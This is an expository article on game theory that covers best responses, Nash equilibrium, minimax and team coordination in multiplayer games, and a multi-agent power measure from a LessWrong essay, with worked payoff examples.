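# Nash Equilibrium and Best Responses Among Agents Whose Objectives Partly Agree

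## Games, payoffs and best responses

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. It covers chess and poker, as well as price wars, traffic, treaty negotiations and teamwork. Its most widely used solution is the Nash equilibrium, in which no participant would gain by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs.

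*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, by Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner (2021), uses the example of a group project. You and your teammates work on one deliverable, everyone's actions affect it, and each of you has your own goal for how it should turn out. How well you can expect to do by your own goal depends on what you assume about your teammates. If they do everything you want, you get the best result the project allows, and if they sabotage you, you get the worst. Both cases are rare, and usually each teammate's goal partly agrees with yours. Stavrianos and Turner begin by holding the teammates' actions fixed and asking for the highest reward you could then expect. An action that earns this expected reward is your best response, and most of what follows builds on this concept.

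### The parts of a game

In the simplest model, the normal-form game, each player chooses one action without first seeing what the others choose. The game consists of a list of players and, for each player, a finite set of actions and a payoff function. An outcome is a combination of actions, one per player, and each player's payoff function assigns a number to every outcome. The definition goes back to Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950) and has hardly changed since. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same definition for AI systems that learn alongside each other, but say "reward" instead of "payoff".

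A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as "heads with probability 0.7, tails with probability 0.3". A pure strategy is the special case in which the player chooses one action for certain. When any player mixes, the outcome depends partly on chance, so the relevant payoff is the expected payoff, which is the sum of the payoffs in each outcome weighted by that outcome's probability. The players randomise independently, so the probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities of each player's action in it.

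A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, holding the other players' strategies fixed. Write sᵢ for player i's strategy, s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else, and uᵢ for player i's expected payoff. Then

BRᵢ(s₋ᵢ) = arg max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

where "arg max" picks out the strategies that reach the maximum. There may be several. The definition is conditional, and it takes no view on whether s₋ᵢ is sensible or likely. A player can best-respond to a foolish opponent, or to an opponent it has misjudged.

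To find a best response, a player only needs to compare the expected payoffs of individual actions. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, used the fact that a mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of the actions in it. An average cannot exceed its largest component, so at least one pure strategy is always a best response. For the same reason, a mixed strategy is a best response only if every action it uses is one too.

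Social welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs. It measures how good an outcome is for the players as a group, but no player has to care about it.

### Payoffs, money and points

A payoff stands for everything the player cares about in an outcome. Textbooks call players "self-interested", which can obscure this. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) explain in *Multiagent Systems* that the word means only that each agent has its own view of which states of the world it likes and acts to bring them about. Those states can include good things happening to other agents.

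In their example, Alice is choosing between a club, a film and a night at home, which she values at 100, 50 and 50 when neither Bob nor Carol is with her. Bob, whom she dislikes, lowers the value of the club by 90 if he is there and the value of the film by 40. Carol, a friend, multiplies the value of either outing by 1.5, after any deduction for Bob. Bob spends 60 per cent of his evenings at the club and Carol 25 per cent, and each goes to the cinema otherwise. Alice's expected values are therefore 51.75 for the club, 46.75 for the film and 50 for staying in, so she goes to the club, even though Bob is usually there and Carol usually isn't. These values already include her feelings about Bob and Carol, so adjusting for them again would be double counting. So far Alice faces an ordinary decision under uncertainty, since Bob and Carol choose where to go at random. It becomes a game if Bob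 starts avoiding her, or if Carol starts going wherever she expects to find Bob.

A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 justifies using numbers for payoffs. It applies to an agent whose preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways, such as preferring A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C. Each outcome can then be given a number so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change that player's preferences.

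An agent maximizes its expected payoff, but not necessarily its expected money. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare a sure 999,999 with an even chance of two million or nothing. If these figures are payoffs, the agent takes the gamble because its expected value is one million, whereas most people offered these amounts in dollars would take the sure 999,999.

Because the unit of each player's payoffs is arbitrary, adding them up to measure social welfare requires assuming a common scale, which best responses do not need. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten leaves every best response in the game unchanged, but may change which outcome has the largest sum. Nash, writing about games in which players can form coalitions, thought it unnecessarily restrictive to assume that different players' payoffs are comparable at all.

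An AI system's payoffs should also be distinguished from the reward signal used in training. Turner later added a warning to the top of Stavrianos's essay that it treats reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals, which Turner now considers a misconception. In Turner's view, a reward in training works more like a learning rate, setting how strongly each piece of data changes the system. If this is right, one cannot infer a trained system's payoffs from the rewards that shaped it.

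### From full agreement to full opposition

Games differ in how far the players want the same things. At one extreme, in common-payoff games, all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. For example, two drivers approaching each other on a road without traffic rules each get 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Their interests agree completely, but they can still fail to coordinate. At the other extreme, in constant-sum games, the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, so with two players one's gain is the other's loss. These games are called zero-sum when the total is zero.

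In a zero-sum game with more than two players, the players' interests need not be opposed. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that any game becomes zero-sum if we add a dummy player who does nothing and whose payoff is the negative of the sum of the others' payoffs.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes a range of games from pure conflict to pure common interest. He illustrates it with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty on separate trains, each deciding whether to get off at the next station. If Moriarty wins a prize when they get off at the same station and Holmes wins it when they don't, the game is pure conflict. If both win by getting off at the same station, whichever it is, their interests coincide. If both win by meeting, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty more at the other, they agree on meeting but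 disagree about where. Schelling took this mixture to be the usual case. In all three versions, each man's best choice depends on what he expects the other to do, so guessing is central.

Schelling also gave a geometrical test for two-player games, in which each outcome is a point with one player's payoff along each axis. The points lie on a rising line in a game of pure common interest, where whatever is better for one player is better for the other, and on a falling line in a game of pure conflict. The game is mixed if one pair of points rises and another falls. Strictly, the lines in the pure cases have to be straight, because two players may rank three outcomes identically and still disagree on whether the middle one is better than a fifty-fifty chance of the other two. That disagreement is a conflict of interest when chance is involved. If the line is straight and rising, one player's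 payoffs are the other's in different units, so a change of scale produces a common-payoff game. A change of scale likewise turns a game with a straight falling line into a constant-sum game.

Schelling called games between pure conflict and pure common interest "mixed-motive games", having rejected "imperfect-correlation game" as dull. The name refers to each player's relation to the other, who is both partner and opponent. Examples include wars, strikes, negotiations, traffic jams and coercing one's own children. The scientific background to the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, which Schelling shared with Robert Aumann, credits him with stressing that almost all decisions involving several people mix conflicting and common interests. Assigning a number to a game's position between the two extremes requires further choices.

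### Three small games

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. One can find the pure-strategy equilibria of a small game by inspecting its payoff table. In the tables here, the row player's payoff comes first, and each player's payoffs from best responses to the other's actions are in bold. A cell with both payoffs in bold is an equilibrium.

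**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, **5** |
| **Defect** | **5**, 0 | **1**, **1** |

In the original story, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent (cooperate with the other suspect) or confess (defect). When both cooperate, each player has 3 and would get 5 by defecting, so neither is best-responding. When only the row player defects, the row player has 5 and would get 3 by switching, so the row player is best-responding. The column player is not, because they have 0 and would get 1 by defecting. The same holds with the roles exchanged. When both defect, each has 1 and would get 0 by switching, so both are best-responding, and this is the game's only equilibrium.

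Defection earns more whatever the other player does: 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. In Nash's terminology, defection dominates cooperation. No equilibrium can contain a dominated strategy. Any table with the same order of payoffs, here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0, is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Social welfare is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if both defect, which is the equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues use a version of the game to show that an equilibrium can leave every player worse off than some other outcome.

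All this assumes that the numbers are payoffs. Suppose instead that they are points in an experiment, and that each player cares about the total points the two of them earn. The payoffs are then 6 each if both cooperate, 5 each if only one defects, and 2 each if both defect. Cooperation is the best response both to cooperation (6 against 5) and to defection (5 against 2). The two players are in a common-payoff game, regardless of how the experimenter's table divides the points between them.

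The opposite mistake is to conclude that a player is selfish because it defects in a game whose table lists payoffs. The 5 and the 3 already include any concern for the other player, so a generous player with those payoffs would defect too. "Selfish" and "altruistic" describe how a player's payoffs depend on everybody's points. In this theory, both kinds of player always maximise their payoffs.

**Stag hunt**

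| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | **4**, **4** | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | **3**, **3** |

The philosopher Brian Skyrms took this game from Rousseau's remark about hunters who desert a deer hunt when a hare runs past. In Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001), a hare is worth 3, and a hunter can catch one alone. A share of a stag is worth 4, but catching a stag takes two hunters, and one who tries alone gets nothing.

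If both hunt stag, each gets 4 and would get 3 by switching to hare, so both are best-responding. If one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, neither is best-responding, because the stag hunter gets 0 and could get 3 by switching, while the hare hunter gets 3 and could get 4. If both hunt hare, each gets 3 and would get 0 by switching. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, with social welfare of 8 when both hunt stag and 6 when both hunt hare. It is mixed-motive by Schelling's test, since a hunter who goes after stag alone does worse than the hare hunter and would prefer to change places, but both players agree on which outcome is best.

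A hunter's best response depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hunt stag. If that probability is p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare pays 3, so stag is the better choice only when p is above three quarters. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 2 from stag, and so hunts hare. Skyrms contrasts this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player always gets a lower payoff by cooperating than by defecting. Stag hunters who trust each other give up nothing by cooperating, but they may not have that trust.

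**Matching Pennies**

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | **1**, −1 | −1, **1** |
| **Tails** | −1, **1** | **1**, −1 |

Each player lays down a penny. The row player wins both if they match, and the column player wins both if they differ. The payoffs sum to zero in every cell, which puts the game at the pure-conflict end of Schelling's line. If both show heads, the row player gets 1 and cannot do better, but the column player gets −1 and would get 1 by switching to tails. After that switch, the row player has −1 and would gain by switching to tails too. The column player would then switch back to heads, and the row player would follow, which returns them to where they began. In every cell exactly one player is best-responding, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

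Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, pure or mixed. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so it must have a mixed one, in which each player shows heads with probability one half. Against an opponent who does this, heads and tails both have an expected payoff of 0, so every strategy is a best response, including the even mixture.

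## Worst case, best case and equilibrium: three assumptions about the other players

A player's best response depends on what the others do, so a player that doesn't know this has to make an assumption. It can assume that the others are trying to hurt it (worst case), that they will do whatever it wants (best case), or that each of them is best-responding given its own goals (equilibrium).

### The three values and their order

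A player who fears the worst looks for a guarantee. Its worst-case value is the most it can secure whatever the others do:

worst-case valueᵢ = max over sᵢ of min over s₋ᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

To apply the formula, player i first finds the lowest expected payoff the others could leave it with for each of its own strategies, then picks a strategy for which this payoff is highest. Game theorists call this a maximin strategy. If the strategy is mixed, the others may respond to its probabilities but not to the action drawn from them.

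The best-case value is what the player would get if it could choose everyone's actions:

best-case valueᵢ = max over s of uᵢ(s)

where s is a full set of strategies, one per player. As with best responses, mixing is no help here, so the best-case value is just the player's highest number anywhere in the payoff table.

If everyone is best-responding, the player gets its payoff at a Nash equilibrium s*:

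uᵢ(s*), where s*ⱼ is in BRⱼ(s*₋ⱼ) for every player j

A game with several equilibria may have several such payoffs.

Comparing these values takes one more number, the minmax value, which reverses the order of choice in the worst case:

minmax valueᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

Here the others commit first, and player i then best-responds. Player i's resulting payoff is the one that matters when players punish each other in repeated games. It also matches the group-project case that Stavrianos and Turner call "everyone plays mean", in which your teammates choose whatever minimizes the reward you can get by best-responding.

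In every finite game,

worst-case value ≤ minmax value ≤ equilibrium payoff ≤ best-case value

The first inequality holds because, for any strategies the other players choose, the payoff that player i's strategy guarantees is at most what it earns against them, which is at most what a best response would earn. This is true of every strategy player i could use, so the highest guaranteed payoff cannot exceed the lowest best-response payoff.

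The second inequality holds because player i is best-responding at s*, so uᵢ(s*) is the highest payoff i can get against s*₋ᵢ. The minmax value is the minimum of i's highest payoff over all the strategies the others could play, including s*₋ᵢ, so it cannot exceed uᵢ(s*). The third inequality holds because the best-case value is the maximum payoff over all strategy profiles, including s*.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, explain more directly why a player never gets less in equilibrium than its maximin strategy guarantees. If it did, it could gain by switching to that strategy, so the outcome would not be an equilibrium.

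### The values in the three small games

In each of the three games introduced earlier, the values are the same for both players.

| Game | Worst-case value | Equilibrium payoff | Best-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates can get 0, while one who defects gets at least 1. Any mixture of the two has an expected payoff below 1 against a defector, so the worst-case value is 1. The best-case value is 5, which a player gets by defecting while the other cooperates.

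The equilibrium payoff is also 1, so each player gets what it would get from an opponent trying to hurt it. The two values are equal because defecting is both the other player's best choice for itself and the choice that does the most harm. But the game is not constant-sum, and both players would prefer the outcome in which each gets 3. Doing no better than their worst case therefore does not show that the players' interests are opposed.

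In the stag hunt, a hunter can guarantee 3 by going after hare, and nobody gets more than 4. Each hunter gets 3 in one pure equilibrium and 4 in the other. In the mixed equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability three quarters and has an expected payoff of 3. Equilibria therefore occur at both ends of the range that the inequalities allow, so knowing that the hunters are in equilibrium does not narrow that range.

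Both hunters reach their best case in the same outcome. Players in a common-payoff game always do, and that outcome is an equilibrium because no player could improve on it. The game may also have worse equilibria.

In matching pennies, a player who always shows heads can lose every time, so this strategy guarantees only −1. Showing heads with probability 1/2 guarantees an expected payoff of 0, and any other mixture guarantees less because the opponent can exploit the more likely side. The best-case value is 1 for each player, but they can't both get it.

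### The minimax theorem

When players can use mixed strategies, the worst-case and minmax values in these games are equal, so it makes no difference who commits first. If the players of matching pennies could use only pure strategies, the row player would get −1 when committing first and 1 when the column player committed first. With mixed strategies, the row player can secure 0 by committing first to an even mixture, and the column player can hold the row player to 0 in the same way.

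John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), proved that mixing always closes the gap between two players with finitely many actions:

max over s₁ of min over s₂ of u₁(s₁, s₂) = min over s₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂)

This is the minimax theorem. It is a theorem about zero-sum games, but as Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out, it also applies to each player's two values in any two-player game. Both sides of the equation contain only player 1's payoffs, so we can replace player 2's payoffs with −u₁ without changing either side, then apply the theorem to the resulting zero-sum game.

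In a two-player constant-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff, which is that player's worst-case value. Let the payoffs always add up to c, and let v₁ be player 1's worst-case value. When player 1 receives u₁, player 2 receives c − u₁, so the most player 2 can guarantee itself is c minus the lowest payoff to which it can hold player 1. That lowest payoff is v₁ by the minimax theorem, so the two worst-case values add up to c. The two equilibrium payoffs also add up to c, and neither is below the player's worst-case value, so each must equal it.

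Equilibrium strategies are also safe in these games. At an equilibrium, player 2 maximises c − u₁ against player 1's strategy, which is the same as minimising u₁. Player 1 already faces the most damaging reply to its strategy, so if player 2 does anything else, player 1 gets at least as much as before.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) attributes the success of AI systems in two-player games to the fact that a player using an exact equilibrium strategy does not lose on average to any opponent, if neither side has a built-in advantage. The programs that surpassed humans at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium rather than to find and exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

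In games that are not constant-sum, this protection can fail even with two players. Hargreaves Heap and Seven discuss an example from the economist John Harsanyi:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **x** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **y** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

The only equilibrium is mixed. The row player chooses x with probability 4/5, the column player chooses x with probability 1/2, and the row player's expected payoff is 3/2. The row player's worst-case value is also 3/2, but to guarantee it the row player must choose x with probability 1/4. If the row player uses its equilibrium strategy and the column player switches to y, the row player's expected payoff falls to 2/5, while the column player's stays the same.

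The column player's equilibrium payoff, 8/5, is likewise what its maximin strategy would guarantee. Robert Aumann found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" in such games.

### What breaks with a third player

Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 loses 1 if all three choose the same side and gets 0 otherwise. The other two want player 1 to lose.

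If the other two players can coordinate, they toss one coin and both choose the side it shows. Player 1 then matches them half the time whichever side it chooses, so its expected payoff is −1/2.

If the opponents must randomise independently, they can do only half as much damage. Suppose they choose heads with probabilities x and y. Player 1 then loses with probability xy if it chooses heads and (1 − x)(1 − y) if it chooses tails, so it chooses whichever has the smaller risk. The product of the two risks is x(1 − x) × y(1 − y), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller risk is at most 1/4. The opponents reach this limit by each choosing heads with probability 1/2. Player 1's minmax value against independent opponents is therefore −1/4.

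The worst-case value is still −1/2. If player 1 has to commit first, its best strategy is to mix evenly, and the opponents can then both choose heads without randomising. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (2024) states more generally that the payoff a player can force is the same against a coordinated coalition, an uncoordinated one or no coalition. Coordination matters only when the opponents commit first and have to be unpredictable to player 1, because independent opponents can't do that without sometimes failing to match each other.

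The minimax theorem fails here because its two sides are −1/2 and −1/4. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, analyzes the same game from the opponents' side and shows that coordination restores the theorem, because the opponents then act as a single player with four actions. They can coordinate without talking during the game. Farina describes a team that writes plans in advance, seals them in envelopes and draws one at random just before play. A clock that both can see would also work if each uses the time to seed the same random number generator.

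How much a team loses by randomising independently depends on the size of the game. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) considers a team playing against one adversary, with payoffs between 0 and 1. It proves that coordination can multiply the team's guaranteed payoff by as much as m^(n−2), where n is the number of players, including the adversary, and m is the number of actions each has. The coin game has three players with two actions each, so the limit is 2, and the game reaches it. With five players and ten actions each, the limit is 1,000. If the team shares a source of randomness, the adversary's minmax value can fall, but its worst-case value stays the same.

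A third player also removes the protection that equilibrium strategies offer in two-player constant-sum games, even if the game remains constant-sum. Suppose the two opponents in the coin game split whatever player 1 loses, which makes the game zero-sum. There is an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses tails and both opponents choose heads. Player 1 loses nothing, and neither opponent can change that by switching alone. But if both switch to tails, player 1 loses 1, which is worse than its worst-case value. Nash equilibrium rules out only gains that one player could make alone, which is enough to protect a player in a two-player constant-sum game because there is only one opponent.

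Player 1 can lose even if the opponents don't conspire. In another equilibrium, both opponents choose tails and player 1 chooses heads. If player 1 follows one equilibrium and the opponents follow the other, everyone is using an equilibrium strategy and player 1 still loses. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in a majority vote among three players. If all vote alike, each gets 0. Otherwise the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the third gets −1. Everyone voting 0 and everyone voting 1 are both equilibria, and a player who follows a different one from the other two gets −1.

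In a symmetric game like this, a player might reasonably hope for at least an equal share of the total, which is 0 here. Ge and colleagues prove that in some such games no strategy can guarantee that share against opponents who use different strategies from each other, even if those opponents randomise independently.

In the Lemonade Stand Game, which Brown and Sandholm use as an example, each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are in equilibrium when they are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many ways to do this, so players who each compute an equilibrium separately will probably not end up evenly spaced. For Pluribus, their six-player poker program, Brown and Sandholm dropped equilibrium as the goal and aimed to beat strong human players.

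### Power in constant-sum games

Stavrianos and Turner use best responses to measure power, roughly the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Turner first thought of power as what an agent could enforce against the best efforts of everyone else, which assumes the worst case. Their final definition takes the others' strategies as given, whatever they are.

Their setting is a Bayesian game. Each player first learns its own type, which determines its goal, and then all players act at once. Chance draws the types from a distribution that everyone knows. A strategy specifies what the player does for each type it might have. Player i's power, given the strategies s, is its best-response payoff averaged over its possible types:

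powerᵢ(s) = average over tᵢ of [max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ; tᵢ)]

Here uᵢ is player i's expected payoff, averaged over the others' possible types and any mixing in their strategies. The formula does not include player i's own strategy, so power measures what the player could achieve, whatever strategy it actually plays.

The theorem concerns games in which the payoffs add up to a constant c, whatever the types and actions. It says that the players' powers add up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which every type of every player is best-responding. The proof has three steps:

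1. For each type, the best-response payoff is at least what the player gets from the strategy it actually uses. Averaging over types, each player's power is at least its expected payoff.
2. Adding up over players, total power is at least the sum of the expected payoffs, which is c.
3. The two sums are equal only if no player's power exceeds its expected payoff. That means no type that can occur would gain by doing something else, which is the definition of equilibrium.

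In matching pennies, each player has only one type, and c is 0. If both players always show heads, the row player's best response is heads and the column player's is tails. Each response gives a payoff of 1 against heads, so total power is 2, even though the payoffs add up to 0 and the players can't both win. If both mix evenly, neither has a response with an expected payoff above 0, so total power is 0.

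The excess of 2 in the first case is what the column player would gain by switching to tails, from −1 to 1. The row player would gain nothing by switching. In general, the excess is the total gain from deviating, which is the sum over players of what each could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. In any game, constant-sum or not, this total is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. So the theorem is a special case of a simple identity:

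total power = social welfare + total gain from deviating

In a constant-sum game, social welfare is the same at every outcome, so total power is lowest exactly at the equilibria. This need not hold in other games. In the stag hunt, total power is 8 at the equilibrium where both hunters go after stag and 6 at the equilibrium where both go after hare. When one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, total power is 7, of which 3 is social welfare and 4 is the gain from deviating.

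The essay appeared on the forum LessWrong under its authors' usernames, midco and TurnTrout (Turner). A commenter, adamShimi, found nothing wrong with the work but objected that it said something "pretty obvious", namely that if one player gets better at a zero-sum game, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner replied that the result had not been obvious beforehand. Turner had expected total power to be constant in every constant-sum game, however badly people played, and at first did not believe the theorem. Turner valued the result because it proved an intuition about conflict using a notion of power for which there were already results about single agents.

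adamShimi became somewhat more positive after rereading the proof, having first missed that each player's power is measured with everyone else's strategy held fixed. But adamShimi also pointed out that this requires finding out what the others will actually do, which is a hard problem in itself.

The objection describes the proof fairly, since the proof compares a maximum with an average and sums the results. Stavrianos and Turner's interpretation of the proof is less secure. They suggest that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them, and Stavrianos explained in the comments that improving your own actions leaves your power unchanged but reduces your opponents'. Your power is unchanged by definition, but whether your opponents' power falls depends on what counts as improving.

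Suppose the column player in matching pennies shows heads 60 per cent of the time, and the row player switches from an even mixture to always showing heads. The switch raises the row player's expected payoff from 0 to 0.2. But the column player could now win every time by showing tails, so the column player's power rises from 0 to 1, and total power rises from 0.2 to 1.2. Total power can therefore rise when a player does better, even though the theorem shows that it is lowest at equilibrium.

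Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, was bothered that total power increases as everyone plays worse, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought that would hide a real effect, because weak players give each other more chances to win.

Stavrianos and Turner also suspected that when all players have identical rewards, total power equals the sum of their best-case values. The example of two drivers without traffic rules shows that this is not always true, even at equilibrium. If each driver chooses a side by tossing a coin, neither can raise their expected payoff above 1/2, so they are in equilibrium. Their total power is then 1, while their best-case values add up to 2.

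### Guarantees, limits and predictions

The worst-case value tells a player what it can count on. To calculate it, a player needs to know only its own payoffs, whereas finding an equilibrium requires knowing the others' too. But a guarantee is not a forecast, because the other players usually have something better to do than cause harm. Hargreaves Heap and Seven illustrate the difference with a game in which the numbers only rank the outcomes and the players use only pure strategies. Both players face the same choices and payoffs, so the table gives the payoffs of just one of them, with that player's own action on the left and the other player's along the top:

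| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| **y** | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| **z** | 8 | 4 | 6 |

A cautious player chooses z, which guarantees 4, while y guarantees 3 and x only 1. If both players are cautious, each gets 6, which is more than the guaranteed 4 and more than the 5 each would get in the only equilibrium, where both choose y. They are not best-responding, since either could get 7 by switching to x while the other stays with z.

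Two maximin players can both do better than in any equilibrium even when mixed strategies are allowed. In another of their examples, the guarantee is 5.5, the only equilibrium gives 5.75, and two maximin players get 6.125 each. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that this can't happen if each player has only two actions, but that it does happen in a range of larger games.

The best-case value is the most a player can get. If even your best case would leave the group project short of what you need, there is no point in trying to persuade your teammates. The best-case value is a poor forecast whenever it depends on sacrifices the others have no reason to make. The players' best cases may also be incompatible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they add up to 10, but no outcome has a social welfare above 6.

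An equilibrium is a prediction that gives nobody a reason to do anything else if everyone expects it. Using it to predict play assumes that the players are good at maximising their payoffs and that they all expect the same equilibrium. For example, a hunter who goes after stag because that is the better equilibrium gets 0 if the other hunter goes after hare, when hunting hare would have guaranteed 3.

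Choosing between equilibria at random can also be worse than playing safe. In another example from Hargreaves Heap and Seven, each player can guarantee a payoff of 2. One equilibrium gives the players 4 and 2, and the other gives them 3 and 5. If each player tosses a coin to decide which equilibrium to follow, they choose different ones half the time and get nothing. Each player's average payoff is 1.75, which is less than the guaranteed 2.

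## How a Nash equilibrium works and why players might reach one

Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. Whether the players have any reason to play it is a harder question, and rationality alone is not enough to give them one.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

The first proof takes less than a page. Start with any set of strategies s, one per player, and replace each player's strategy with a best response to what the others do in s. In Nash's wording, the new set "counters" the old one. A player may have several best responses, so s may have several counters, and BR(s) stands for all of them. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that counters itself:

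s → BR(s), and s* is an equilibrium exactly when s* is in BR(s*)

A Nash equilibrium s* is a fixed point of the map from s to BR(s), so proving that an equilibrium exists means proving that this map has a fixed point.

In the stag hunt, suppose each hunter goes after stag with the same probability p. Stag then has an expected payoff of 4p and hare pays 3, which gives the following best responses:

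| Probability p of hunting stag | Best responses to p | Is p one of them? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Between 0 and 3/4 | 0 | No |
| 3/4 | Every probability from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Between 3/4 and 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes |

A graph of this fits inside a square, with p along the bottom and the best responses up the side. The line runs along the bottom edge until p reaches 3/4, climbs straight to the top, and then follows the top edge. The fixed points are where the line meets the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Any unbroken line from the left side of the square to the right side must meet that diagonal. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash used, extends this idea to any number of players and actions.

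Mixing keeps the line unbroken because, if two strategies are both best responses, so is every mixture of them. These mixtures form the vertical piece at 3/4. With pure strategies alone, there would be only isolated points. The stag hunt would keep its two pure equilibria, but matching pennies would have no equilibrium. Mixing also makes expected payoffs change smoothly with the probabilities, which the theorem also requires.

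A player with a finite number of actions always has a best response, but a player with infinitely many may not. Suppose two players each name a whole number of any size, and the higher number wins. Whatever strategy the other uses, each player can bring its chance of winning as close to 1 as it likes by naming a large enough number. They can't both win almost every time, so at least one of them could always do better, and the game has no equilibrium.

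In 1951 Nash gave a second proof, which replaces the set of best responses with a single adjustment. For each action that would earn more than its current strategy, a player adds weight equal to the gain, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Suppose both players in matching pennies show heads. The row player changes nothing. The column player would gain 2 by switching to tails, so it adds a weight of 2 to tails, keeps the weight of 1 on heads, and after rescaling shows tails with probability 2/3.

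This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some combination of strategies unchanged. That combination must be an equilibrium. Each player uses at least one action that earns no more than the player's average, so that action gains no weight. If another action earned more than the average, it would gain weight, and the rescaling would lower the first action's probability, changing the strategies.

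The proofs show that an equilibrium exists but do not give a practical way to find one. Repeating the adjustment may not lead to an equilibrium, and computing one can be very hard. Nash's second proof also shows that a symmetric game always has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, because the adjustment treats identical players identically.

### Why a player who mixes must be indifferent

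An equilibrium strategy uses only best responses, so a player who mixes two actions must expect the same payoff from both. The other player's behaviour makes the player indifferent between them.

Let q be the probability that hunter 2 hunts stag. Hunter 1 is indifferent between stag and hare when 4q = 3, so q must be 3/4. The same calculation for hunter 2 shows that hunter 1 must also hunt stag with probability 3/4. They both hunt stag 9/16 of the time and both hunt hare 1/16 of the time. The remaining 3/8 of the time, one of them hunts stag alone and gets nothing.

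In the mixed equilibrium, each hunter's probability of hunting stag depends on the other hunter's payoffs, which is hard to see when both hunters have the same payoffs. Suppose a hare is worth only 2 to hunter 1, and everything else stays the same. Hunter 1's probability stays at 3/4, even though hare is now less attractive to hunter 1, because hunter 2's payoffs have not changed. Hunter 2's probability falls to 1/2, the value of q that solves 4q = 2.

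This is an odd account of behaviour because an indifferent hunter has no reason to choose stag with probability 3/4 rather than 1/2 or 1, yet the equilibrium requires 3/4. John Harsanyi proposed an answer in 1973, now known as purification. Real players' payoffs vary a little from day to day in ways that others can't see. Each player does what is best given its payoffs that day, and to everyone else this looks like randomising.

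In this version, a hare is worth 3 + a to each hunter, where a is a private whim, equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 and independent of the other hunter's. If the other hunter goes after stag with probability p, hunting stag is better whenever a is below 4p − 3. The chance of that is (4p − 3 + 0.1)/0.2, which must equal p in a symmetric equilibrium, so p ≈ 0.763. If the whims range only from −0.01 to 0.01, p is about 0.751, and as the range shrinks to zero, p approaches 3/4. Neither hunter randomizes, and each is almost never indifferent. Harsanyi proved that in almost all games every equilibrium, pure or mixed, is the limit of pure equilibria in games with small independent whims of this kind.

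### What rationality alone implies

An equilibrium, mixed or pure, is a set of strategies that are each a best response to the others. Players who choose at the same moment can't reach one by adjusting to each other, and Bernheim (1984) argued in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* that rationality alone doesn't lead them to one either. Players who haven't seen the others' choices can only best-respond to their beliefs about those choices, and rational players can hold wrong beliefs. Imagining that the game is repeated doesn't solve the problem, because players who know about the repetition are in a different, larger game.

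Bernheim asked what follows if it is common knowledge that everyone is rational, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each player's action must then be a best response to some belief about what the other player will do. That belief may give positive probability only to actions that the other player could justify with a belief that meets the same condition. Bernheim called the strategies that can be justified this way "rationalizable". Pearce (1984) independently arrived at the same concept in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*.

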